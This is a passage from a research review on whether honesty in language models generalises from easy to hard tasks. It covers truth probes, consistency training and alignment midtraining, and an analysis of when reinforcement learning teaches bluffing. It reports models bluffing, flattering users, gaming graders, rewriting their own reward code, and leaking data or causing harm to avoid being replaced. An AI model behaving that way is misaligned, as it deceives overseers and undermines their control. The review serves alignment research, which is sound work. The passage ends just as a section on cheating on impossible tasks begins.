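Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a true and a false statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means that every true statement ranks above every false one, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 0 means that every false statement ranks above every true one. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so nobody has to choose a cutoff score above which a statement counts as true.

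When trained on easy questions, the best type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's own answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The probe trained on easy questions therefore recovered about 75% of the gap, compared with 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. Most of the information about the correct answers could still be read from the model even when it was giving wrong answers to harder questions. The share recovered varied from 40% for science questions to 92% for hemisphere questions and review sentiment. For capital cities it was −103%, because the floor and ceiling were only 0.04 apart.

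Probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the truth, but those on later layers sometimes switched to predicting Bob's answer. Easy questions also helped methods that need no labels. Two such methods each recovered 54% of the gap when Mallen and colleagues fitted them to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when fitted to all the questions.

These results show that people can sometimes read the truth from a model that does not report it. They don't show that training on easy tasks makes a model truthful, because Mallen and colleagues chose when each model would be wrong. The fine-tuning also taught the models correct answers in Alice's contexts, which may have made the truth easier to find than it would be in a model that had learned to give false answers without being deliberately trained to.

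### Easy labels and unlabelled hard questions

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested methods like these on data with more natural competing features. The study assumed that developers have a pre-trained model, correct labels for a much easier task, and unlabelled examples of the hard task. It used the correct answers to the hard examples only to score the methods and set performance ceilings. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, neither of them trained as an assistant.

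The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. Adding other sets of simple statements made little difference in an early trial. To judge a new claim, the researchers gave it to the model twice, once followed by a word such as "True" and once by a word such as "False", and recorded the activations each time. They subtracted the average activation for each word, so that the probe would not simply detect which word came last. The score is then:

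score = *w* · (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻)

Here *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are the adjusted activations for the two versions, and *w* is the direction the probe learned from the number comparisons.

Unsupervised methods use the hard examples but no labels. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a claim and its denial get confident and opposite scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the direction along which the differences between the activations for a claim and its denial vary most. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, which are then added with their labels to the prompt for the next round of labelling.

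Canavan and colleagues thought earlier evaluations had made such methods look better than they were. Their data often had no feature that stood out more than truth, contained equal numbers of true and false examples, and included only questions the model could answer. The researchers built datasets that lacked each of these advantages.

#### A professor who is right half the time

For the first of these datasets, the researchers took word problems from GSM8K and asked the model which of two solutions was correct. They then added a line in which a professor gives an answer that matches one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead added extra punctuation to one solution, and within 2 points when they changed the tense of one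 solution. They think the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model's activations.

A fall in overall accuracy understates how often a method follows the professor. Suppose a method scores 80% without the cue. With the cue, it scores 90% when the professor is right and 46%, worse than guessing, when the professor is wrong. The average falls only 12 points, to 68%. An easy-to-hard test using this design should report the two halves separately, because only the cases where the professor is wrong show whether the method follows the truth.

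On two other datasets, the methods often gave answers that matched a different property from the one the prompt asked about. The LIAR dataset contains political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of many PCA probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. On comments from a news site, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, but every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

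The probe trained on easy examples was among the methods that failed here. Those examples compared numbers and contained no professors or politics, so their labels neither rewarded nor penalised following either one. The probe's direction could therefore overlap with these features without lowering its training score.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar limit. Probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lying in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other kinds in models that had only been pre-trained. Training a model as an assistant may therefore make sycophantic lying harder to detect, and the results from Canavan and colleagues' base models could be optimistic in this respect.

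Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to recognise when they had lied. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but the AUROC on other kinds reached only 0.70 to 0.75. The detectors carried over best between similar settings. For example, a detector trained on a model's denials that it could do a task also worked when a model deliberately played chess badly. Some of the labels for what counted as a lie are uncertain, because it is hard to tell a lie from a change of mind, and a second check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

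#### When almost every example is safe

Developers who want to detect rare failures may have thousands of harmless examples and few or no harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues simulated this situation with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. They varied the share of safe sequences in the training set from 50% to 99% and 100%, and tested whether each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones.

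The easy-trained probe had its best results here. With the 70-billion-parameter model it reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The probe was trained only on number comparisons, so the makeup of the command data could not affect it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached only 0.67. CCS reached 0.75 with that model when the training set was balanced, so the smaller model's activations contained more of the relevant information than the easy-trained probe captured.

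Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between them matters when choosing a sequence of models to test. A researcher who tested only the smaller model might conclude that truth about numbers has little bearing on the safety of computer commands, while testing only the larger might lead to too much trust in the method on other tasks. Even with an AUROC of 0.87, the method makes many mistakes when malicious sequences are rare.

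Unbalanced data did not always harm the unsupervised methods. On the word problems, CCS and PCA did about as well or better when every solution in the training set was wrong, but much worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both kinds of imbalance to harm performance. If every claim in a set is wrong, subtracting the averages should remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the final word.

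Another advantage of the easy-trained probe is that its labels show which end of the scale means "true". An unsupervised probe can separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is which, so Canavan and colleagues had to pick the direction that gave the higher AUROC. That required knowing the answers, which developers would not have for tasks that nobody can check.

#### Questions without a correct answer

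A method should also be less confident about questions that have no correct answer or that the model cannot answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to word problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the opinions.

They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let *G* be the scores for the mathematical solutions, *P* the scores for the political opinions, and *X* an equal mixture of the two:

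Relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*)

Var(*X*) = ½ Var(*G*) + ½ Var(*P*) + ¼ (mean of *G* − mean of *P*)²

Var is the variance. Some invented cases show how the formula works:

| Scores for political opinions | Var(*G*) | Var(*P*) | Difference in means | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the middle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Slightly spread out | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 80% |
| As spread out as the mathematics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
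| All equally high | 1 | 0 | 2 | 33% |

Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method scored below 60%, although some ranked the mathematical solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the work, describes two ways the methods failed. Some unsupervised methods learned to tell mathematics from politics, which pushed the averages apart. Others treated opinions as ordinary factual claims, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal ones as correct.

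The researchers acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, since few real datasets combine arithmetic with gun policy. But the result matters for any test that treats a confident answer as evidence of knowledge. A probe may give a hard question a high score even when the model has no answer to hide, and an experimenter could then blame the model's motives for a failure of ability.

Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any model's weights, and their models answered without writing out any reasoning. The easy tasks, such as comparing two numbers, differed from the hard ones, such as inspecting computer commands, in subject and format as well as difficulty. The study is strong evidence that a direction learned from easy truths can be skewed towards other features, but weaker evidence about what a model would do after fine-tuning on easy tasks. It also did not test a series of difficulty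 levels, so it can't show the difficulty at which the problem begins.

### Training for plausible and consistent answers

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano anticipated that training on correct answers to easy questions might not be enough, and suggested also training the model to give plausible answers to the hard ones. A trainer who cannot judge the tone of a French sentence can still recognise what kind of answer is wanted. If the question is whether the writer is angry or sad, a model might reply that "en colère" means "angry", which is true but doesn't answer the question. It might instead reply that a particular word makes sadness more likely. The trainer can reward the second reply without knowing whether it is correct.

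Trainers could then check for consistency by comparing the tone the model reports with the literal meaning of the sentence, or by asking about the same expression in several contexts and penalising inconsistent answers. This would remove models that answer the wrong question or contradict themselves. The remaining models would either tell the truth or, as Christiano put it, bullshit very convincingly. He hoped that accuracy on these questions would be the easiest option for a model already trained to be accurate on others.

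Canavan and colleagues tried a simple version of this combination. They trained a probe both on correct labels for number comparisons and on the CCS requirement that a hard claim and its denial should get opposite scores. They also combined 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some tracked truth. In one version, each probe counted positively or negatively depending on how often it agreed with the rest. In another, probes that did better on the easy task got more weight. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on number comparisons got about 55 times as much weight as one at 0.5.

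These methods sometimes helped, but never reliably. Combinations of PCA probes were the only ones to favour accuracy over political leaning on LIAR, but they failed to separate explicit comments from toxic ones. Requiring opposite claims to get opposite scores does not favour truth over other features. A probe that scores solutions by whether the professor supports them meets this requirement perfectly, because the professor cannot support both.

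#### Consistency can reinforce a bad habit

Training the whole model to be consistent can make this problem worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to misbehave in controlled ways and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, none of which needs correct labels from people.

The sycophancy experiment closely resembles an easy-to-hard test. Researchers trained models to check users' answers to problems about greatest common divisors. All the users in the training data were right, so a model could learn either to check the calculation or to agree. The researchers then tested the models on users who were wrong, and kept the sycophantic ones for the next stage.

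One of the methods, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), records the model's answer to a question without a misleading cue, then trains the model to give the same answer when the cue is present. Activation consistency training (ACT) does the same with activations instead of answers. The other five methods produce new training examples from the model's own answers, for instance by choosing the most confident of three answers or by asking the model to revise its draft.

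| Bad habit before consistency training | Share of runs that reduced it, all methods | Average change with BCT, in points | Average change with ACT, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how the task is graded | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow harmful training | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on misleading clues in reviews | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

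Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how stable each habit is. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, so consistency training could reinforce it. Models that exploited the grading did so in many different ways, so consistency training disrupted those habits. If they are right, the method would help least against the instrumental policy, because pleasing the grader is one rule that applies to every question.

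Selecting among answers seems to have contributed to the rise in sycophancy. Training models on their own answers without choosing between them barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), while choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its drafts raised it by 7.8. The effect also depended on the starting model. Among Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions and left it almost unchanged in the versions trained to follow instructions. Earlier studies had found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy, but those studies started with models whose answers were usually honest when no cue was present.

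The experiment doesn't refute Christiano's proposal, which would train for consistency alongside correct answers to easy questions instead of relying on the model's own answers. But it shows that the order of training matters. If training on easy questions has already taught the model to agree with people, later training for consistency may spread that habit to more questions.

#### Labels that match what the model believes

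The choice of easy questions may matter as much as the checks on hard ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training a model to admit its own factual mistakes, a habit that carried over to admitting hidden objectives. To find out why, the researchers chose difficult questions that the model got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to make admissions that were true but contradicted what it appeared to believe, and much of it returned when the admissions were false but matched that apparent belief.

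Correct labels may not be enough for a test of honesty. If the model confidently believes a wrong answer to an easy question, training it on the correct label rewards it for saying something it does not believe. Experimenters can avoid this by asking the model the questions before training and leaving out those it consistently gets wrong.

### Shaping the model before fine-tuning

Before a model sees any easy tasks, developers can also try to influence which rule it will learn from them. In alignment midtraining, they train a pre-trained model on documents about how AI systems should behave, then fine-tune it. They hope the documents will determine which rule the model learns when the fine-tuning examples fit more than one.

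Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed with a toy example that training a model on explanatory documents before fine-tuning can change how it generalises from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two models on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

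The method also helped on agentic tasks, in which a model takes actions over many steps. Li and colleagues placed models in a company's email system, where they could leak data or cause other harm to avoid being replaced. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B, far lower than either step achieved alone.

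OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had studied how text about AI affects the behaviour of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

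On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour scored highest and the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour scored lowest, as expected. The difference was smaller on questions from a textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents. The two midtrained copies did about equally well on five of seven chat evaluations, and the copy trained on bad behaviour did better on one of the other two, a test of concern for human well-being. On agentic tasks, including tests of secret rule-breaking and impossible coding problems, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

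A developer who relied on the multiple-choice questions would therefore have seen an improvement that did not carry over to the agentic tasks, which are much closer to the work that people struggle to check. OpenAI trained only one model per condition and used one collection of documents, and the researchers say that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Li and colleagues used documents that explained the reasons for particular principles, and followed midtraining with examples of the intended behaviour. Either difference could explain their better results.

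Anthropic has reported that teaching a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling an evaluation lowered its misalignment on that evaluation but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, had wider effects.

Even when midtraining works, a small amount of contrary training can undo it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose ships' crews for trading runs. They first trained the models on documents about either a dispatcher who follows a charter of rules or one who maximises profit. They then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested them where the motives conflicted. The model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time.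 But when they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The two versions of this model were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both could describe the charter, and they said about equally often that they preferred following the rules to making a profit. Asking the model about its motives would have missed the change, but giving it tasks where those motives lead to different behaviour revealed it immediately. The result also supports Christiano's worry about predictable mistakes in training data, because a few labels that consistently favour the grader's opinion over the truth might be enough to determine what the model learns from thousands of ambiguous ones.

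Baines and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks, using a different model. After ordinary fine-tuning, midtraining on the charter had raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, it raised the rate by only 8 points, and models with and without the midtraining both came to prefer profit. When the model could reason in writing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the more profitable crew.

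## Whether reinforcement learning teaches bluffing as tasks get harder

In Baines and colleagues' shipping tasks, the reward was ambiguous because following the rules and maximising profit led to the same choice. A reward can also favour the wrong answer, and this is more likely on harder tasks. Suppose a grader can check one kind of answer but must accept another kind unchecked. The less often the model succeeds at the checkable kind, the more it gains from giving the other. Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when this teaches a model to bluff, that is, to give a wrong answer that earns a reward because the grader cannot check it.

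### A grader that can confirm a bug but not its absence

One example is a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because a program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried. A developer who wants the model to recognise correct programs therefore has to reward "correct" without proof, and will also reward it on programs whose bugs the tests miss.

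| | "Correct" | "Buggy", with an input that fails | "Buggy", with an input that doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy program | *b* (a bluff) | *r* | 0 |
| Correct program | *b* (the right answer) | Impossible | 0 |

On a buggy program, the bluff earns *b* every time. An honest attempt to find the bug earns *r*, but only if it succeeds. If the checker accepts a share *p* of the model's attempts, an attempt earns *p* × *r* on average. Attempts therefore pay better than bluffs when

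*pr* / *b* > 1

Bottman and Oblomkov's baseline prediction is that honesty survives training above this threshold and collapses below it, with *p* measured before reinforcement learning starts.

The researchers ran most of their experiments on their Datalog puzzles, where "the conclusion follows" corresponds to "correct" and earns *b* even without a valid proof. They could have checked this answer too, but they wanted a controlled stand-in for code. "It doesn't follow" earns *r* if the model also correctly lists everything that does follow.

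Suppose *r* is 1.4 times *b*. The model that started on puzzles with proofs two levels deep had a success rate of 0.77, and 0.77 × 1.4 = 1.08, which is above 1, so these payoffs favour honesty. The model that started on puzzles with proofs three levels deep had a success rate of 0.66, and 0.66 × 1.4 = 0.92, which is below 1, so the same payoffs favour bluffing.

The training method reinforces answers that earn more than the average for their group of eight. Suppose a bluff earns *b* = 1, a successful attempt earns *r* = 1.4, and a group answering a depth-3 puzzle contains two bluffs and six attempts. With a success rate of 0.66, the attempts earn 0.924 on average, so the group's average is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.924) / 8 = 0.943. The bluffs are 0.057 above this and the attempts average 0.019 below it, so training makes bluffing more common. With a success rate of 0.77, attempts would earn 1.078 on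 average, more than a bluff, and training would make bluffing rarer.

The experiments included almost exactly this case, with *r*/*b* at 1.39. The researchers measured honesty as the share of puzzles with underivable conclusions on which the model said the conclusion could not be derived. At depth 2, honesty dipped and then climbed back to 94–98%. At depth 3, it fell from 94% to 4–15% and recovered only to 20–47% by the end of training.

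The researchers had also fine-tuned the depth-3 model for longer, so a comparison within that one model is better evidence that the success rate matters. They first trained it by rewarding only answers with valid proofs or lists, which raised its success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. With the same payoffs as before, the model then stayed mostly honest in all three runs.

### How well the threshold held

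Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction with seven starting models. They said honesty had collapsed if it ended at 20% or less, and had survived if it ended at 60% or more.

| Starting model | *p* | Nearest *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed | Nearest *pr*/*b* at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, improved first | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
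| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, improved first | 0.77 | None collapsed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Primary-school mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed, and some runs slightly below 1 also did not collapse. The ranges for code are wide, and most of the values in the table come from a single run.

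In the mathematics experiment, the safe answer was "I don't know", so collapse meant giving that answer even to problems the model could solve. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. For a model with success rate *p*, answering has the higher expected reward when λ is below *p* / (1 − *p*). At a success rate of 0.701, the model should keep answering if the penalty is below about 2.3. If harder problems lowered the success rate to 0.5, any penalty above 1 would make "I don't know" the better choice. A penalty that encourages sensible caution on easy problems could therefore teach a model to stop trying on hard ones.

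The threshold also depends on the training algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) but left out the standard step of dividing each answer's score by the spread of rewards in its group. They calculate that including it would lower the threshold for their depth-2 model to *r* = *b*, or a *pr*/*b* of 0.77.

### The early dip

The baseline leaves out the correct programs. On these, "correct" is the right answer, so training pushes the model towards it. Much of this push carries over to buggy programs, because the same weights produce both verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov add a correction term, κ, and predict that a training step increases honesty when

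*p̃r* / *b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × (*W*ₒ*c*) / (*W*ₜ*b*)

The new symbols have these meanings:

- *p̃* is the success rate on buggy programs, with more weight on those where the model still wavers between the two verdicts.
- *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure how undecided the model is about buggy and correct programs respectively. Each program adds *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the chance that the model calls it buggy.
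- *c* is how much less the wrong verdict earns than the right one on correct programs.
- *s* is how strongly training on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with training on other buggy programs.

For code, *c* equals *b*. Suppose *s* is 1, there are equally many correct and buggy programs, and the model calls each program buggy half the time. Then κ is 1, and the ratio has to exceed 2 before honesty rises. Now suppose the model learns to call each correct program buggy only 5% of the time, but still calls each buggy one buggy half the time. Each correct program's contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, so κ falls to 0.19.

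This explains why honesty can fall first and recover later. Early in training, bluffing is more common because the model is still learning to recognise correct programs. After that, bluffing depends mainly on the baseline comparison. In the depth-2 runs with a ratio of 1.07 or 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering. On code, where 1 + κ started at about 2.1, honesty in the runs with a ratio of 1.25 fell nearly to zero and was still rising when training ended.

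The researchers checked the explanation by training one code model on buggy programs alone, which removes the correction term. After ten steps, it recognised 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% when the training set also contained correct ones. But by step 30 it called every correct program buggy, though it had judged 80% of them correctly before reinforcement learning.

The formula gives only the direction of a single small step, and it averages over how individual programs affect one another. It is less precise about when honesty will recover. In five Datalog runs, the two sides of the inequality became equal between steps 11 and 18, but honesty didn't start to rise until steps 29 to 34. Part of the delay comes from the optimiser, which keeps moving the weights in the direction of earlier steps for a while. Experimenters who stop a run during the dip could therefore conclude that a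 reward teaches bluffing when longer training would have restored honesty.

### A race between bluffing and getting better

Below the threshold, bluffs get more reward than attempts, so the model makes fewer attempts. But a checker that rewards attempts only if they are valid also improves the ones the model still makes. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. Honesty recovers if the success rate rises enough while the model still makes plenty of attempts, but not if the model stops making attempts first.

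At depth 2 with a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in the four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took the ratio above 1. With a starting ratio of 0.93, honesty recovered in one of two runs. The two runs looked alike for the first 30 steps, and honesty initially fell lower in the one that recovered.

To show that runs survived because the model improved, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave a reward of *r* at random, whether or not the attempt was valid, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. Both rewards had the same expected value at the start, but the lottery gave no extra reward for better attempts. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five checker runs survived and two ended between survival and collapse, while all nine lottery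 runs collapsed.

As expected, in depth-2 runs above the threshold, where the model kept making attempts, the success rate of its attempts stayed at 0.77 under the lottery but rose to 0.86 or 0.87 under the checker. In the runs at 0.95, almost all of the improvement came from better attempts rather than from the model giving up on the puzzles it found hardest.

The researchers also built a mathematical model of the race and used it to predict the results of the depth-3 runs at 0.92 before they finished. The model predicted that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and that every run with the lottery would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker recovered fully, but they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery. Three runs are too few to test the predicted probabilities well, but the checker still did better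 than the lottery, as predicted.

The lottery is an artificial reward, but it resembles a grader who cannot tell valid work from invalid work and approves a fairly constant share of it. Such a grader may initially reward honest attempts as much as a reliable checker does, without giving the model any reason to improve them. Honesty would then be unlikely to recover on the hardest tasks, where grading is least reliable.

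### Paying too much for the honest answer

A developer might try to prevent bluffing by giving a much larger reward for a confirmed bug. But training on buggy programs can also affect how the model judges correct ones, just as training on correct programs affects how it judges buggy ones. If the effect from the buggy programs is too strong, the model starts to call correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that for code, this would happen at a ratio of about 2.2.

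They trained both code models at ratios of 2 and 3. At 2, the models recognized 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps, similar to the 80% and 74% before reinforcement learning. At 3, these figures fell to 13% and 30% within 40 steps and had recovered only to 45% and 52% by step 100. Meanwhile, the models identified 93% and 87% of the buggy programs, so an experimenter who scored only those would have thought the higher reward worked very well.

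The puzzles allowed higher payoffs. A valid proof earned 1, more than *b*, so the model had a stronger incentive to recognise conclusions that did follow. The estimated ceiling at depth 2 was about 4, above every ratio the researchers tried. They recommend keeping the ratio comfortably above 1 but below the ceiling, and measuring the success rate on the model in training.

This makes it difficult to choose one fixed reward for a sequence of increasingly hard tasks. If *r*/*b* is 2.5, multiplying it by a success rate of 0.8 gives 2, close to the measured ceiling for code, but multiplying it by a success rate of 0.36 gives 0.9, below the baseline. A developer would have to adjust the reward values as the success rate changed, or give no reward for unproved answers. The second option works for the puzzles but not for code, since tests cannot prove that a program is correct.

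### Generous pay first

The race suggests a way to train with payoffs that would otherwise favour bluffing. Developers can start with a high reward for honest attempts, keep the checker, and lower the reward once the model succeeds more often. According to the formula, lowering it is safe once the current success rate times the new *r*/*b* exceeds 1.

At depth 2, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, as calculated from the original success rate. The success rate had risen to 0.866 by then, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Over another 100 steps, the model stayed between 89% and 99% honest and avoided the deep fall in honesty seen in models trained at the lower ratio from the start.

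The benefit was larger at depth 3, where the generous phase was the earlier training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. After that phase, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended at 78% to 82%, while the original model ended at 20% to 47% under the same rewards. But the researchers tested only one generously trained model at each depth, so all three depth-3 runs started from the same model.

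The checker also matters during the generous phase. When the researchers replaced it with the lottery at depth 2, the success rate stayed at about 0.76. After the same cut, honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%. So the model can sometimes recover even if the cut comes too early according to the formula, possibly because the generous rewards have already taken it past the early dip.

### The truth remained readable

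The researchers also checked whether the models that bluffed had lost the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a probe on the depth-2 model's activations to detect whether a conclusion followed. They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed.

The probe still ranked the puzzles well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but its scores had shifted. At its original cutoff, it classified 55% to 98% of the invalid conclusions as valid, which matched the answers the models now gave. An experimenter who looked only at these classifications might have thought that the models no longer distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones. In the models that stayed honest or recovered, the original cutoff still gave 91% to 99.6% accuracy.

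These results suggest a motive failure in the collapsed depth-2 models, although the probe could show only that the information was present, not that the model could use it to answer honestly. Bottman and Oblomkov did not report the same check at depth 3, where the question of ability matters more.

### Training at each difficulty is not transfer

The researchers trained the depth-2 models on depth-2 puzzles and the depth-3 models on depth-3 puzzles, so these experiments do not test easy-to-hard generalisation. The results show how a reward can come to favour dishonesty when tasks get harder and developers keep training on them, but not whether a model that learned to be honest at depth 2 would stay honest at depth 3 without further training.

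To test this, experimenters could train several copies of the same model at depth 2, some with a ratio above 1 and some below, and then score them at depth 3 without further rewards. If copies that were honest at depth 2 began to bluff at depth 3, rewards at depth 3 could not be the cause. The experimenters would then have to find out whether those copies had learned to bluff whenever an attempt was likely to fail, or could not do the harder puzzles.

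The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps or fewer, so the exact thresholds may not apply to larger models or longer training. In earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues, more capable agents sometimes did worse on the true reward. In these experiments, however, a more capable model succeeds more often, which can make honesty earn more reward than bluffing. Whether greater capability helps or harms therefore depends on which of the two it makes more rewarding.

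### Whether bad behaviour spreads from the tasks that taught it

If training on some tasks teaches a model to cheat or bluff, the habit may spread to tasks it never trained on. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward, beginning with flattery. Gaming the earlier tasks made models more likely to game the later ones, and models trained on the whole series occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their own reward. The series ranked tasks by how serious the gaming was, not by how hard the tasks were to do or check.

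In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) looked directly at task difficulty in emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They first fine-tuned each language model on bad answers from one of 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). Misalignment spread more to other subjects with the same task than to other tasks. For example, a model that learned to give bad medical advice was likely to give bad financial advice too.

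To vary difficulty, Askin and colleagues built an artificial language with five domains and six tasks. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They trained a small model from scratch and taught it to prefer one answer, which they labelled "aligned". They then fine-tuned it on the other answer in a single domain. They counted a task as harder if the model had been less accurate on it before this fine-tuning.

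Misalignment learned on harder tasks spread less to other domains, partly because the model learned the misaligned answer less thoroughly in the training domain. The trend weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers measured the spread relative to misalignment in the training domain.

They suggest that a model uses the same internal computations in every domain for a task it has learned well, so changing those computations in one domain also changes its behaviour in the others. For a task it has learned poorly, the model may use separate computations for each domain, so a change in one affects the others less.

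When the share of misaligned answers in the pre-training data rose from 32.5% to 100%, misalignment in the other domains also roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, misalignment stayed between 15% and 18%. A model that has seen many bad answers to hard tasks may therefore need less encouragement to give bad answers in other domains.

This is a reason to take bad habits learned on easy tasks seriously, since developers train on many tasks that models already do well. But the experiment tested whether misalignment spread to the same task in other domains, not whether it spread from an easy task to a harder one. If models use separate computations for hard tasks, a habit learned on easy tasks might not carry over. The evidence also comes from only six tasks in an artificial language, where "misaligned" was a label for one of two harmless answers.

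Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer some indirect support for the idea that shared computations matter. The closer a test question was to the harmful training examples in the original model's activations, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of models and training data. They did not vary difficulty, but their method could help predict which hard tasks a bad habit learned on easy tasks will spread to.

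Good behaviour can spread too. When Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned language models on good answers to one type of task in one subject, misalignment usually fell to near zero across a much broader set of questions. The models had received safety training before the researchers made them misaligned, so the good answers may have restored earlier behaviour rather than taught something new.

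### Cheating on impossible tasks

An impossible task is the extreme case of a hard task. No honest attempt can succeed, so a reward that gives no credit for admitting failure favours any false claim of success that the grader might accept. Developers use such tasks to test whether their models cheat or admit that they cannot do what the user asked.

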